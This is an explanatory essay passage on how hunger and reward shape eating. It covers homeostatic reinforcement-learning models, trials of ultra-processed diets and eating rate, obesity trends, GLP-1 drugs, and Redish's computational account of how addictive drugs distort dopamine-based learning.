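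A year later the same laboratory found evidence for a different explanation. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) stimulated the cells of well-fed mice for an hour without food, then stopped and offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after an overnight fast. Delaying the food by half an hour after stimulation reduced the effect only modestly. The mice would not press a lever to turn the cells off, as they should have if they were simply trying to escape a bad feeling. They did press a lever to turn the cells on, but only if they had learned to use it with food around. The researchers concluded that activity in these cells makes later food more rewarding. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes the lingering effect to neuropeptide Y, a chemical that the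 cells release.

Both explanations could be partly right. Hunger with no food in prospect may be unpleasant and also make the next meal taste better.

### Reward as a reduction in drive

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) defined reward in terms of bodily need, which removed much of the conflict between homeostasis and maximizing reward. Their definition revived an idea the psychologist Clark Hull put forward in the 1940s.

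Their model describes the body by a list of quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature. Each quantity h has a set point h*, the level that is best for the animal. Drive, D, is the distance of the whole body H from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how steeply drive grows with distance. When both are 2, drive is ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note. If a meal changes the body by an amount K, its reward is the drop in drive:

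r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose energy is the only quantity, and let n be 4 and m be 2, so drive is the square of the energy deficit. A meal supplies 2 units of energy.

| Deficit before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (at the set point) | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is three times as rewarding at a deficit of 10 as at a deficit of 4, and it is punishing at the set point.

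Other needs also affect the reward for eating. Suppose the animal with an energy deficit of 4 also has a water deficit of 10. Its drive is √(4⁴ + 10⁴), or about 101.3, and the meal lowers it only to about 100.1. The reward for eating drops from 12 to 1.2, so a very thirsty animal has little interest in food. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar cases in real animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

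The central result of the model is that maximizing discounted reward is the same as minimizing discounted deviation from the set points. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on, until the animal reaches its set point. The first reward is D₀ − D₁, the next is D₁ − D₂, and the discount factor γ shrinks each later one. Adding them up and collecting terms gives:

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

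The animal can't change its starting drive, D₀. As long as γ is less than 1, it can increase its total reward only by reducing the sum in the second bracket, which is its discounted future drive.

If γ is 0.9, an animal with an energy deficit of 4 gets a total discounted reward of 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6 from eating two meals straight away. If it waits one step first, it gets 0.9 × 12 + 0.81 × 4 = 14.04, even if its deficit doesn't grow in the meantime. Without discounting, both plans would bring 16, and the animal would have no reason to hurry. Keramati and Gutkin offer this to explain why animals discount future rewards at all, but animals also have other reasons to prefer early rewards, such as the chance of dying before a late one arrives.

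The result follows from the definition of reward, so evidence that brains work this way has to come from behaviour and physiology. Hungrier rats work harder for food, which is consistent with the table. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the model to dopamine responses that depend on both the taste of salt and the animal's need for it. The activity of AgRP neurons looks like a physical measure of the drive for food, but it drops when food appears, whereas drive in the model falls only when the body changes.

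### How a taste gets its value

Digestion takes far longer than swallowing. If reward had to wait until a meal had repaired the deficit, an animal could hardly tell which of its recent actions had earned it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what a food will do for the body and calculates the reward from this estimate immediately. They write the estimate as K̂ to distinguish it from K, the real effect:

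r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

They support this with an experiment on drinking that David McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group, pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and these birds soon switched to it, then stopped pecking once they had drunk enough. For the other group, it delivered the same amount of water through a tube into the stomach, and these birds never switched. However McFarland divided the water between the mouth and the tube, the birds stopped after the same total amount. The birds therefore needed water in the mouth to learn which key to peck, but water delivered by either route counted toward making them stop.

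The estimate can be innate, learned or both. An animal can like sugar without learning to, and it can learn the value of other flavours. In experiments by Anthony Sclafani and colleagues, rats drank two flavoured waters with no calories. A pump sent a starchy solution into the rat's stomach when it drank one flavour and plain water when it drank the other. The rats came to strongly prefer the flavour paired with starch. Ivan de Araujo and colleagues (2008) found that mice genetically unable to taste sweetness still learned to prefer sugar water to plain water.

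These findings complicate the lesson of McFarland's experiment. An animal can learn from nutrients in its gut even without a rewarding taste, so taste can't be the only source of the learning signal. In the model, what happens in the gut would correct K̂ over many meals, and the flavour would then bring reward based on the corrected K̂ as soon as the animal tasted it.

Hunger can also change which flavour an animal likes. Chen and colleagues offered mice strawberry and orange gels with no calories. For four days they stimulated each mouse's AgRP neurons before giving it the flavour it liked less, and gave it the other flavour without stimulation. Afterwards, the mice preferred the flavour they had liked less. Since neither gel provided nourishment, the mice had learned to value the flavour because it was rewarding when they were hungry. A person may come to love an ordinary soup in the same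 way after eating it when hungry on cold mountain walks.

### Eating by the clock and by the buzzer

Animals also learn to deal with a need before it arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe a 1980 experiment in which rats received a distinctive signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent that regulated its temperature learned the same response, because a small early deviation prevented a larger one later.

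The body also prepares for meals in advance. It releases insulin before eating begins, which limits the later rise in blood sugar. In people and rats with regular mealtimes, ghrelin rises shortly before the usual hour. Someone who always has lunch at one o'clock may therefore be hungry at one, even after an unusually large breakfast.

In 1983, the psychologist Harvey Weingarten showed that a learned signal can make a full animal eat, in an experiment described in *Harvey P. Weingarten and Cue-Potentiated Feeding* (Perszyk and Small, 2023). Six times a day for 11 days, hungry rats heard a buzzer and saw a light for four and a half minutes, and evaporated milk arrived in the last 30 seconds. Between meals they heard a pure tone that never came with food. For the next 21 days, the rats could drink the same milk whenever they liked, but they still started to eat as soon as the buzzer and light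 came on, as quickly as they had when hungry. The tone had no such effect.

The table suggests how this might happen. A meal that brought a reward of 36 during training would bring −4 at the set point. A learner that stored a single value for the buzzer would still expect something good when it was full, so its stored value would be wrong even though its reward function was working. A learner that also took its bodily state into account, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, could learn that the buzzer is worth following only during hunger.

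A wrong value of this kind should fade with experience, but Weingarten's rats responded to the buzzer throughout the three weeks. Perhaps they still found milk somewhat rewarding when full, in which case they weren't making much of a mistake. In a second experiment, Weingarten compared days with and without the signal. The rats made up for the extra meals by eating less later, so their daily total was almost the same. These were lean rats on an ordinary diet. As of 2023, according to Perszyk and Small, nobody had tested whether obese animals or people fail to compensate. They do cite an experiment in which overweight children ate more at a buffet if they had smelled the food first, whereas children of a healthy weight did not.

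Signals like the buzzer don't seem to fully recreate hunger. Petrovich et al. (2007) used a place as the signal instead, and concluded that it produced something closer to a craving for a specific food than a general desire to eat. *Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning* used a similar method with mice and attributed their extra eating mainly to the food reward they had received in that place, and less to having been hungry there.

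Chen and colleagues stimulated the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour and then let them eat an unfamiliar kind of pellet. On later days, the mice ate far more of these pellets than before, even without stimulation and with plenty of chow at home. The effect disappeared after they had free access to the pellets in their home cage for a night. Apparently, the mice had learned the value of the pellets while artificially hungry and needed to eat them in an ordinary state to correct it.

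### Why would this learner ever overeat?

A learner with the reward function in the table should stop eating at its set point, or within one meal of it, because more food would leave it worse off. If hunger works like this, people with plenty of food should not become fatter than is healthy. Keramati and Gutkin recognize that obesity is a problem for this account and suggest several explanations. Each attributes overeating to a fault in the reward rather than in the learner's forecasts.

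Their most developed suggestion is a bonus for delicious food, T, that doesn't depend on need:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

The model's bonus for tasty food is based on experiments in which stimulating opioid receptors in a reward area of the brain made animals eat more fatty food, and on evidence that stimulating the brain's reward system can keep animals eating long after they have met their energy needs. If drive is the square of the deficit, and a dish supplies the usual 2 units of energy plus a reward bonus of 8, then eating it at the set point brings a reward of −4 + 8 = 4, so the learner has another helping. At 2 units above the set point, a further helping brings 4 − 16 + 8 = −4, and the learner stops. It behaves as if its set point were 2 units higher. In general, a bonus of T shifts the apparent set point by T/(2K), where K is the energy per helping. A dish with the same bonus and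 twice the energy per helping would shift it by only 1, so the model predicts that people will overshoot their needs most with food that is delicious but low in energy.

In simulations, learners preferred such food to plain food with the same energy, and those with access to it settled above their set point. This reproduces overeating well, but Keramati and Gutkin took the bonus from experiments rather than deriving it from bodily need. The model doesn't explain why a brain that evolved to regulate energy would have such a bonus.

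Another possibility is that taste gives a wrong estimate of what food does to the body. The proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable assumes that this estimate, K̂, is right on average. If a sweetener tastes as though it supplies 2 units but supplies none, a learner with a deficit of 4 gets a reward of 12 from every sip and still has a deficit of 4. That could explain a liking for saccharin. It explains lasting obesity much less well, because once the learner is above its set point, any food that seems nourishing has a negative reward. A wrong estimate alone could carry the learner past its set point by less than one meal. Slow signals from the gut could add to the overshoot, but the learner should then eat less until it had used up the excess.

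Keramati and Gutkin also mention that experience might move the set point, but leave this for future work. If months of rich food raised a person's set point by 10 units, the weight that used to satisfy them would leave a deficit of 10, and a meal at that weight would bring a reward of 36. The idea is plausible, but without a rule for when and how far the set point moves, it can fit almost any weight.

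Some physiologists doubt that body weight has a set point and think it settles where the forces pushing it up and down balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that this balance point can serve as the set point in their equations. That may be true mathematically, but if the taste and price of food are among those forces, the balance point will change when they do. Drive would then measure the distance from the weight a person tends towards with a particular food supply, which may be well above the weight that is good for them.

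## Why does hunger guide people badly where food is plentiful?

In the latest national survey, from August 2021 to August 2023, 40.3 per cent of adults in the United States had obesity, defined as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 30. Among adults under 75, the share rose from 13.4 per cent in 1960–1962 to 40.8 per cent in that survey (Fryar, Afful and Saif, 2026, *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults*). Human genes can't have changed much in sixty years, so the cause must be how people live.

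Plentiful food doesn't have this effect everywhere. The NCD Risk Factor Collaboration (2026), in *Obesity rise plateaus in developed nations and accelerates in developing nations*, estimated obesity in 200 countries from 1980 to 2024. The rise slowed or stopped in most rich Western countries after about 2000, but it is still speeding up in many poorer ones. Obesity rates also differ widely among rich countries. For 2024, O'Hare (2026), in *Obesity rates levelling off and even declining in many nations*, gives 40–43 per cent of adults in the United States, 27–30 per cent in the United Kingdom and 11–12 per cent in France. In Japan it was 4 per cent of women and 8 per cent of men. Food is plentiful in France and Japan too, so abundance alone is not enough to make hunger mislead people.

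### Eating more or moving less

*Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) compared the daily energy use of 4,213 adults from 34 populations. The volunteers drank water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The body loses the hydrogen only as water but the oxygen as both water and carbon dioxide, so the difference in how fast they disappear shows how much carbon dioxide a person has produced. Energy use can be calculated from that amount.

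People in richer populations used more energy in total because they had bigger bodies, but about 6 per cent less for their size than people in the poorest populations. That gap came mostly from the energy the body uses at rest, and the energy people spent on activity did not drop significantly. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania used about as much energy for their size as Americans did. Lower expenditure explained roughly a tenth of the extra fatness in richer populations, and McGrosky and colleagues attribute most of the rest to people eating more or absorbing more of what they eat.

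They inferred this without directly measuring what people ate, and comparing different populations at a single time can't establish cause. Exercise might also help appetite match need, and their method would count that as an effect of diet. But studies over time support their conclusion. *Doubly labelled water assessment of energy expenditure* (2017) reports that the energy people spent on activity did not fall while obesity rose.

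In the 25 populations with data on diet, people were fatter where more of their calories came from ultra-processed food. This category, from the NOVA classification, covers industrial products made mostly from cheap refined ingredients and additives, such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and many ready meals.

### A month on a hospital ward

Kevin Hall, then at the US National Institutes of Health, ran the first randomized trial of whether ultra-processed food makes people overeat. In the trial, published as *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019), ten men and ten women lived on a research ward for 28 days. Their average age was 31 and their average BMI was 27. They ate an ultra-processed diet and an unprocessed one for two weeks each, in random order. At each of three daily meals they had up to an hour to eat as much or as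 little as they liked, and they could snack all day. The food on offer came to about twice what they needed. As served, the meals in the two diets contained nearly the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. The researchers told the participants that this was not a weight-loss study and hid their daily weights from them.

People ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. About 280 of these came from carbohydrate and 230 from fat, while protein hardly changed. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. Some of this change was probably water, because they also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet. Measured body fat rose by 0.4 kg on the ultra-processed diet and fell by 0.3 kg on the unprocessed one.

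Participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant and familiar, and their ratings of hunger, fullness, satisfaction and how much more they could eat didn't differ significantly either. But Hall and colleagues adjusted the appetite ratings for the calories people had eaten, so the ratings show only that neither diet was detectably more filling per calorie, not that people felt no fuller after 500 extra kilocalories. Either fullness was only loosely tied to calories, or people on the ultra-processed diet did feel fuller and kept eating anyway. In both cases, they weren't eating more because they were hungrier.

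Blood tests showed that after two weeks of unprocessed food, people had more peptide YY, which suppresses appetite, than after the ultra-processed diet. They also had less of the hunger hormone ghrelin than at the start of the study. Losing weight normally raises ghrelin, so something about the unprocessed food may have kept hunger down while people lost weight.

These results fit poorly with Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model, which explains overeating by a bonus for delicious food. The participants didn't find the ultra-processed meals more delicious. The model also predicts that people overeat most when tasty food is low in energy, but the solid food in the ultra-processed diet had about 85 per cent more energy per gram.

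### Does the excess last?

A Japanese trial in 2024 found a bigger difference, 813.5 kilocalories a day, but in only nine men who spent one week on each diet. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (2026) points out that the men knew which diet they were on, and that the diets differed a good deal in fibre.

A longer trial in England gave more modest results. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), 55 adults received two diets for eight weeks each, both of which followed the official British guide to healthy eating. People lost weight on both, but less on ultra-processed food (1.05 per cent of their body weight) than on minimally processed food (2.06 per cent). So ultra-processed food needn't make people gain weight if it meets nutritional guidelines.

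Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*, doubt that the case against processing is sound. They argue that the effect in Hall's trial was probably temporary. Intake fell by about 25 kilocalories each day on the ultra-processed diet and by about 8 on the unprocessed diet. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have closed about three weeks after the two-week period ended. But trends like this usually flatten out, and in the second week the gap was still 459 kilocalories. The difference after eight weeks in England also suggests that some of the effect lasts.

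A surplus of 500 kilocalories a day can't last at that size. Hall and colleagues published a rule of thumb in 2011 that a permanent increase of 24 kilocalories a day eventually adds about a kilogram of body weight. By that rule, an extra 500 a day would add about 20 kg, which is more than most people have gained. An extra 200 a day would add about 8 kg, which is still enough to be a public health concern.

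Rutigliani and colleagues object more convincingly that ultra-processed food has made up a roughly constant share of the American diet since the late 1980s, while obesity has kept rising. The category also includes many wholegrain breads and cereals, which most nutritionists recommend. The category is probably too broad to be the real cause of obesity, so it is more useful to ask which properties of the food lead people to overeat.

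### What is it about the food?

One possible explanation is protein leverage, which Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer proposed in 2005. They suggested that people tend to eat until they have had enough protein, so they take in more fat and carbohydrate when protein makes up less of their food. This would explain why people in Hall's trial ate about the same amount of protein on both diets. Protein supplied 15.6 per cent of the calories offered in the unprocessed diet and 14 per cent in the ultra-processed one. To get the same amount of protein from the ultra-processed diet, someone would have to eat about 1.11 times as much (15.6 ÷ 14), or about 280 extra kilocalories on a daily intake of 2,500. Hall and colleagues calculated that protein leverage could explain at most about half of the extra calories people ate on the ultra-processed diet. They also wondered why, if people wanted protein,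 they didn't choose the foods that had more of it.

Another possible explanation is that people ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 kilocalories a minute, perhaps because the food was softer. The gut takes time to signal fullness. If the delay is ten minutes, someone eating 17 kilocalories a minute faster takes in 170 more before stopping, or 510 over three meals. The ten minutes are only an illustration and the close match with Hall's figure is luck, but even a short delay can matter. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* (2020) also favours energy density and eating speed over extra deliciousness as the explanation for Hall's result.

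In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one of foods whose texture slows eating and the other of foods that people eat quickly. Eating speed affected how much people ate, and the effect persisted. In an 11-day trial, *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* (2026), people who ate less because their food was slow to eat didn't make up for it later. These are the most informative of the recent trials because they changed how much people ate without much changing how processed the food was.

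Energy density matters too. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (2025) reanalysed data from Hall's trial to see which foods people chose at meals. On the unprocessed diet they favoured foods with less than 1 kilocalorie per gram, mostly fruit and vegetables. Their meals weighed 57 per cent more than the ultra-processed meals but contained about 110 fewer kilocalories.

*Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* (2022), which also drew on Hall's meals, argues that people are sensitive to calories when a meal is rich in energy, rather than simply eating a certain weight of food. But people compensate poorly when researchers secretly change how much energy a dish contains. Both findings make sense if people judge a dish by the effects similar dishes have had on them. The homeostatic model uses such an estimate, and a familiar-looking dish with twice the usual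 calories would make that estimate wrong.

Combining fat and carbohydrate may add to the problem. Few natural foods contain a lot of both, though milk does. Alexandra DiFeliceantonio, Dana Small and colleagues (2018) had people bid money for familiar snacks while lying in a brain scanner. People bid more for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for those with mainly one or the other, although the snacks had the same calories and people liked them equally. The combined snacks also produced a stronger response in the striatum. People estimated the energy in the mainly fatty snacks more accurately than in the other two kinds.

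People can therefore want a food more without liking it more, so Hall's pleasantness ratings can't rule out that the ultra-processed meals were more rewarding. The gut can also supply reward without taste, as it did for the mice that couldn't taste sweetness, and a questionnaire about flavour gives people no way to report this.

No trial has yet separated the effects of all these properties. Soft, energy-dense food also tends to be low in protein and to mix fat with starch or sugar, and manufacturers have good reason to combine these properties.

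### Why is there no better brake?

The general explanation is evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that served ancestors well serves their descendants badly in a different environment. This explanation is hard to test because almost any bad habit can be made to fit it, but more specific versions make predictions.

The geneticist James Neel suggested in 1962 that famines had favoured "thrifty" genes, which help people to store fat when food is plentiful. The biologist John Speakman objects that if famine had selected strongly for fatness over many thousands of years, almost everyone would now carry these genes and almost everyone in a rich country would be obese. In 2016 he and Guanlin Wang reported that nine of 115 genetic variants that affect BMI showed signs of natural selection, and that in five of those nine, selection had favoured the leaner version. At least one variant is a good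 candidate for a thrifty gene, since it raises BMI and shows signs of selection. It is common among Samoans but very rare in most of the world.

Speakman proposes instead that the genes are "drifty". The risk of starvation sets a lower limit on an animal's fatness, and the risk of being too slow to escape a predator sets an upper one. Perhaps two million years ago, human ancestors became good enough at defending themselves that predators no longer weeded out the fat ones. Mutations that loosened the upper limit could then spread or disappear by chance. This drift explains why people vary so much in fatness, which the thrifty account struggles to explain. However, the proposal is less secure than Speakman's criticism of Neel, because weak selection on hundreds of genes at once would also leave few traces.

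The body seems to defend better against losing weight than against gaining it. David Polidori, Hall and colleagues (2016) studied people taking canagliflozin, a diabetes drug that makes them lose about 360 kilocalories of sugar a day in their urine without noticing. They lost only a few kilograms, because their appetite rose by about 100 kilocalories a day for every kilogram lost. The response to leptin is similarly lopsided, since a fall in leptin makes people hungry but injecting extra does little for most people with obesity.

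Keramati and Gutkin's model penalizes a surplus as much as a deficit of the same size. In that model, a taste bonus of 8 carried the learner 2 units past its set point. If a surplus counted for only a tenth as much, the same bonus would carry it 20 units past. With so small a penalty, convenience, company or a slightly late feeling of fullness could cause overeating, even if the food weren't exceptionally delicious.

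### Why many people stay lean

In 1990 Claude Bouchard and colleagues published an experiment in which 12 pairs of young male identical twins ate 1,000 kilocalories a day more than they needed, six days a week for 100 days. They gained 8 kg on average, but one man gained about 4 kg and another more than 13. Twins in the same pair tended to gain similar amounts. From broader studies of twins and families, researchers estimate that genetic differences account for roughly half or more of the variation in BMI within a population.

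Many of these genes act on appetite. Adults with two copies of the higher-risk version of the FTO gene weigh about 3 kg more than those with none. When researchers gave children a test meal, carriers ate more energy-dense food, but they burned no less energy than other children after adjusting for body size. A lean person surrounded by cheap pastries may just lose interest in them sooner, without having to resist them.

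Genetic differences within a country can't explain why Americans are so much heavier than the French, or than Americans were in 1960. The NCD Risk Factor Collaboration found that body weight has changed quite differently in countries with similar economies and technology, and suggests that school meals, eating customs, education and the price of healthy food all play a part. For example, a French office worker who eats at set times with colleagues has fewer occasions for the stop signal to fail. This explanation is plausible, but there is hardly any data to test it across countries.

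### What GLP-1 drugs change

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. The body breaks it down within minutes, but semaglutide, a drug that imitates it, lasts long enough to be injected once a week. Such drugs act on the brainstem and on the hypothalamus, which contains the AgRP neurons. John Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave semaglutide to 30 people with obesity for 12 weeks. Over a day of test meals, the participants ate 24 per cent less than they did on placebo. They also felt less hungry, had fewer cravings and were less keen on fatty food.

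The effects on weight are large:

| Trial | Drug | Duration | Average weight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP 1 (2021), 1,961 adults | Semaglutide | 68 weeks | 14.9%, against 2.4% on placebo |
| SURMOUNT-5 (2025), 751 adults | Tirzepatide, which also imitates the gut hormone GIP | 72 weeks | 20.2%, against 13.7% on semaglutide |
| TRIUMPH-4 (2025), 445 adults with knee arthritis | Retatrutide, which imitates three hormones | 68 weeks | 28.7% at the highest dose, against 2.1% on placebo |

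People regain weight when they stop taking the drugs. A year after treatment ended, participants in STEP 1 had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost. Sam West and colleagues (2026) pooled 37 studies of weight-loss drugs and found that people regained about 0.4 kg a month after stopping, a rate that would return them to their starting weight in less than two years. These drugs don't explain why obesity levelled off in so many rich countries, since that mostly happened before many people were taking them. Majid Ezzati, who led the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration's analysis, told O'Hare that it was probably too early to see the drugs' effect on whole populations.

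GLP-1 drugs may also reduce drinking. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults with alcohol use disorder who weren't seeking treatment. After about two months, the semaglutide group drank less than the placebo group in a laboratory session where they could have their favourite drinks. In daily life they also craved alcohol less and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on about as many days. In an earlier, larger trial, Mette Klausen and colleagues (2022) gave exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, or a placebo to 127 patients in treatment for alcohol use disorder. Exenatide reduced heavy drinking no more than the placebo did, although it seemed to help the 30 or so patients who also had obesity.

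If the effect on alcohol holds up, the drugs do more than imitate a full stomach, and may make several kinds of reward less attractive. Alternatively, people may drink less simply because the drugs make them feel slightly sick.

### Which signal is at fault?

Judged by welfare, most of the evidence suggests that the reward from food doesn't track what is good for the person. Rich food is rewarding even to people who don't need it, and surplus energy causes too little displeasure to stop them eating. Much of the harm comes decades later, so people discount it to almost nothing. Sutskever's remark that hunger misleads people is therefore slightly inaccurate. In Hall's trial, the signal to stop eating failed on the ultra-processed diet, even though people weren't hungrier.

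People regain weight after treatment ends, which supports this diagnosis. If they had overeaten mainly because they had learned to expect too much from food, a year of smaller meals should have corrected their expectations, and they should have stayed lighter without the drug. This evidence is not conclusive, though, because the drug was suppressing their hunger during those meals. A learner that takes its bodily state into account might not apply what it learned then once it was hungry again.

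Learned values contribute to overeating. Someone who has often bought a pastry at the station will want one on seeing the bakery, even when full, much as Weingarten's full rats drank milk when the buzzer sounded. People also misjudge how much energy a food contains, which distorts the estimate that reward depends on. But these errors should shrink with experience, and they probably could not by themselves keep a person 20 kg overweight for thirty years.

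A corrupted learning signal is the least well supported of the possible faults. Sharmili Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues (2023) had people of normal weight add a small daily snack to their usual diet for eight weeks. One group's snack was high in fat and sugar, and the other's was low in both. The high-fat, high-sugar group came to like low-fat food less, and their brains responded more strongly to a milkshake. Their brain responses also changed in a learning task unrelated to food. They hadn't gained more weight than the other group, so the snack itself probably caused these changes. The change in taste is a shift in reward. The change in the learning task could be an early sign of a distorted error signal, or their brains may only have become more responsive.

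If rich food corrupted learning as addictive drugs may, it should cause a large surge of dopamine. Valerie Darcey, Hall and colleagues (2025) looked for such a surge in 50 young adults with BMIs from 20 to 45. They used a scanning method that can detect the dopamine released by addictive drugs, in which a radioactive tracer competes with dopamine for receptors. On average, the scans showed no significant rise in dopamine after people drank a milkshake high in fat and sugar. Individual responses varied widely and weren't related to body fat. The method misses small changes, so milkshakes may still release some dopamine, but probably far less than many addictive drugs do.

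## How can a drug corrupt the signal that the brain learns from?

Addictive drugs act on dopamine more directly than food does. Cocaine stops the cells that release dopamine from taking it back up. Amphetamine makes these cells release more of it, nicotine excites them, and heroin quiets other cells that normally inhibit them. If dopamine carries something like the brain's prediction error, a drug can make an outcome register as better than expected when it wasn't.

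### A benefit that isn't there

In *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* (1997), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge argued that drugs that make people feel good "give a false signal of a fitness benefit". They blamed pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, which are new in evolutionary terms and bypass the systems that normally process information about the world. People may then keep using a drug that no longer gives them any pleasure. Drugs that block bad feelings carry a different risk, because anxiety and pain are often useful defences, though Nesse and Berridge thought people can often take such drugs safely.

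Their argument depends on drugs being new. If hundreds of generations had encountered drugs, selection would probably have produced some resistance. Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008), in *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, reply that people and their ancestors have always encountered drugs. Plants make nicotine, morphine and cocaine to poison the animals that eat them. Tobacco plants altered to produce less nicotine lost three times as much leaf to animals as normal plants did. Human liver enzymes break down such poisons, and selection seems to have kept the genes for these enzymes working. In Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, unusually many people have extra copies of a gene whose enzyme breaks down opiates and amphetamine-like compounds. The opium poppy is native to the region around Turkey, and people in Ethiopia and Arabia chew khat, a plant with amphetamine-like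 effects.

This is good evidence against a drug-free past, but weaker evidence against the claim about purity and injection. *The Prehistory of Psychoactive Drug Use* (Hagen and Tushingham, 2019) describes a version of the argument in which the brain's reward system evolved long before pipes, cigarette papers and hypodermic syringes. A chewed leaf releases a weak dose slowly, and whatever the person swallows passes through the liver before it reaches the brain. Most of a smoked or injected drug reaches the brain before it passes through the liver, so liver enzymes offer little protection.

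Even if Nesse and Berridge are right, a false signal of benefit doesn't by itself explain addiction. A calorie-free sweetener also signals a benefit it doesn't provide, but few people become addicted to it.

### A surge that no prediction can cancel

The neuroscientist David Redish proposed a more specific fault in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). In ordinary temporal-difference learning, the error falls to zero once value correctly predicts the reward, and learning stops. Redish assumed that a drug adds a surge of dopamine, D, which is there however well the learner predicted the dose. In the notation of the kitchen example, the error on taking the drug becomes:

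δ = max( r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D )

"Max" means the larger of the two quantities in the brackets. The first is the ordinary prediction error plus the surge, and the second is the surge alone. When the drug turns out worse than expected, the ordinary error is negative, so the larger quantity is the surge alone and the error cancels none of it.

Suppose that taking the drug is a single step with a reward of 1 and no discounting. Let D be 0.025, as in Redish's simulations, and let the learning rate be 0.1. The value starts at 0 and takes about 36 doses to reach 1. From then on the floor applies, and each dose adds 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 to the value, so after 400 more doses it has doubled to about 2.

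| Doses | Value with no surge | Value with the surge but no floor | Value with the surge and the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 36 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.025 | 1.16 |
| 436 | 1.00 | 1.025 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.025 | 3.41 |

Without the floor, the surge works like the fixed bonus in the kitchen example, and the drug's value settles at 1.025. With the floor, a learner who values the drug at 1.5 and gets a reward of 1 registers a small pleasant surprise when they should be disappointed by 0.5, so the drug's value keeps rising. The size of the reward matters much less than the floor. The value of an ordinary reward of 5 rises to 5 and stays there. The drug's reward is only 1, but its value passes 5 about 1,600 doses after it passes 1.

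Redish assumed the floor rather than deriving it from measurements. He mentions that dopamine cells respond much less strongly to a missing reward than to an unexpected one, so disappointment may be a weak signal. But even a weak signal would stop the growth. If the learner in the example registered only a tenth of its disappointment, the value would settle at 1.25, where a tenth of the shortfall offsets the surge.

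In Redish's account, people first take a drug for its ordinary reward, and the surge gradually turns this into compulsion. This can happen without the drug becoming more pleasant or the brain becoming more sensitive to it. Redish's simulated agents choose between options in proportion to their values, so they don't always choose the drug. After 436 doses, an agent choosing between a drug worth 2 and a meal worth 1 picks the drug two times in three. If the alternative is worth 3, it picks the drug only two times in five. Redish suggests that this is why some drug users cut down when a clinic gives them vouchers for staying off drugs. He predicts that vouchers work best early on, since the drug's value keeps rising and the voucher's does not.

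### Price, cues and smaller doses

A learner whose value for a drug keeps rising should become less and less sensitive to its price. Redish simulated agents at different prices and measured how often they chose each reward, as a share of how often they chose it when it was free. The slope of this share against price was −1.5 for natural rewards and −0.8 for drugs, so a price of 0.2 cut choices of natural rewards by about 30 per cent and of drugs by about 16 per cent. The theory of rational addiction, in which users weigh present and future costs, predicts no such difference.

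Drug users respond to price, but less than people do with most other goods. This is weak evidence that drugs corrupt the learning signal, because many other things could produce the same pattern. For example, Redish (2021) points out in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that people would pay almost anything for oxygen, and that the poet Osip Mandelstam went on writing in the gulag.

The model also predicts two bursts of dopamine in an experienced user. With food, the burst moves from the meal to the cue before it, as it moved from the juice to the light in Schultz's monkeys. With a drug, the cue should come to produce a burst, but the dose should keep producing one too. Paul Phillips and colleagues had already seen this in 2003, in rats that had learned to associate a light and sound with cocaine. In 2009, Brandon Aragona and colleagues found both bursts again, but the cue raised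 dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, while the drug raised it in the surrounding shell. Redish's equation has only one error signal, so it doesn't explain why the bursts occur in different places.

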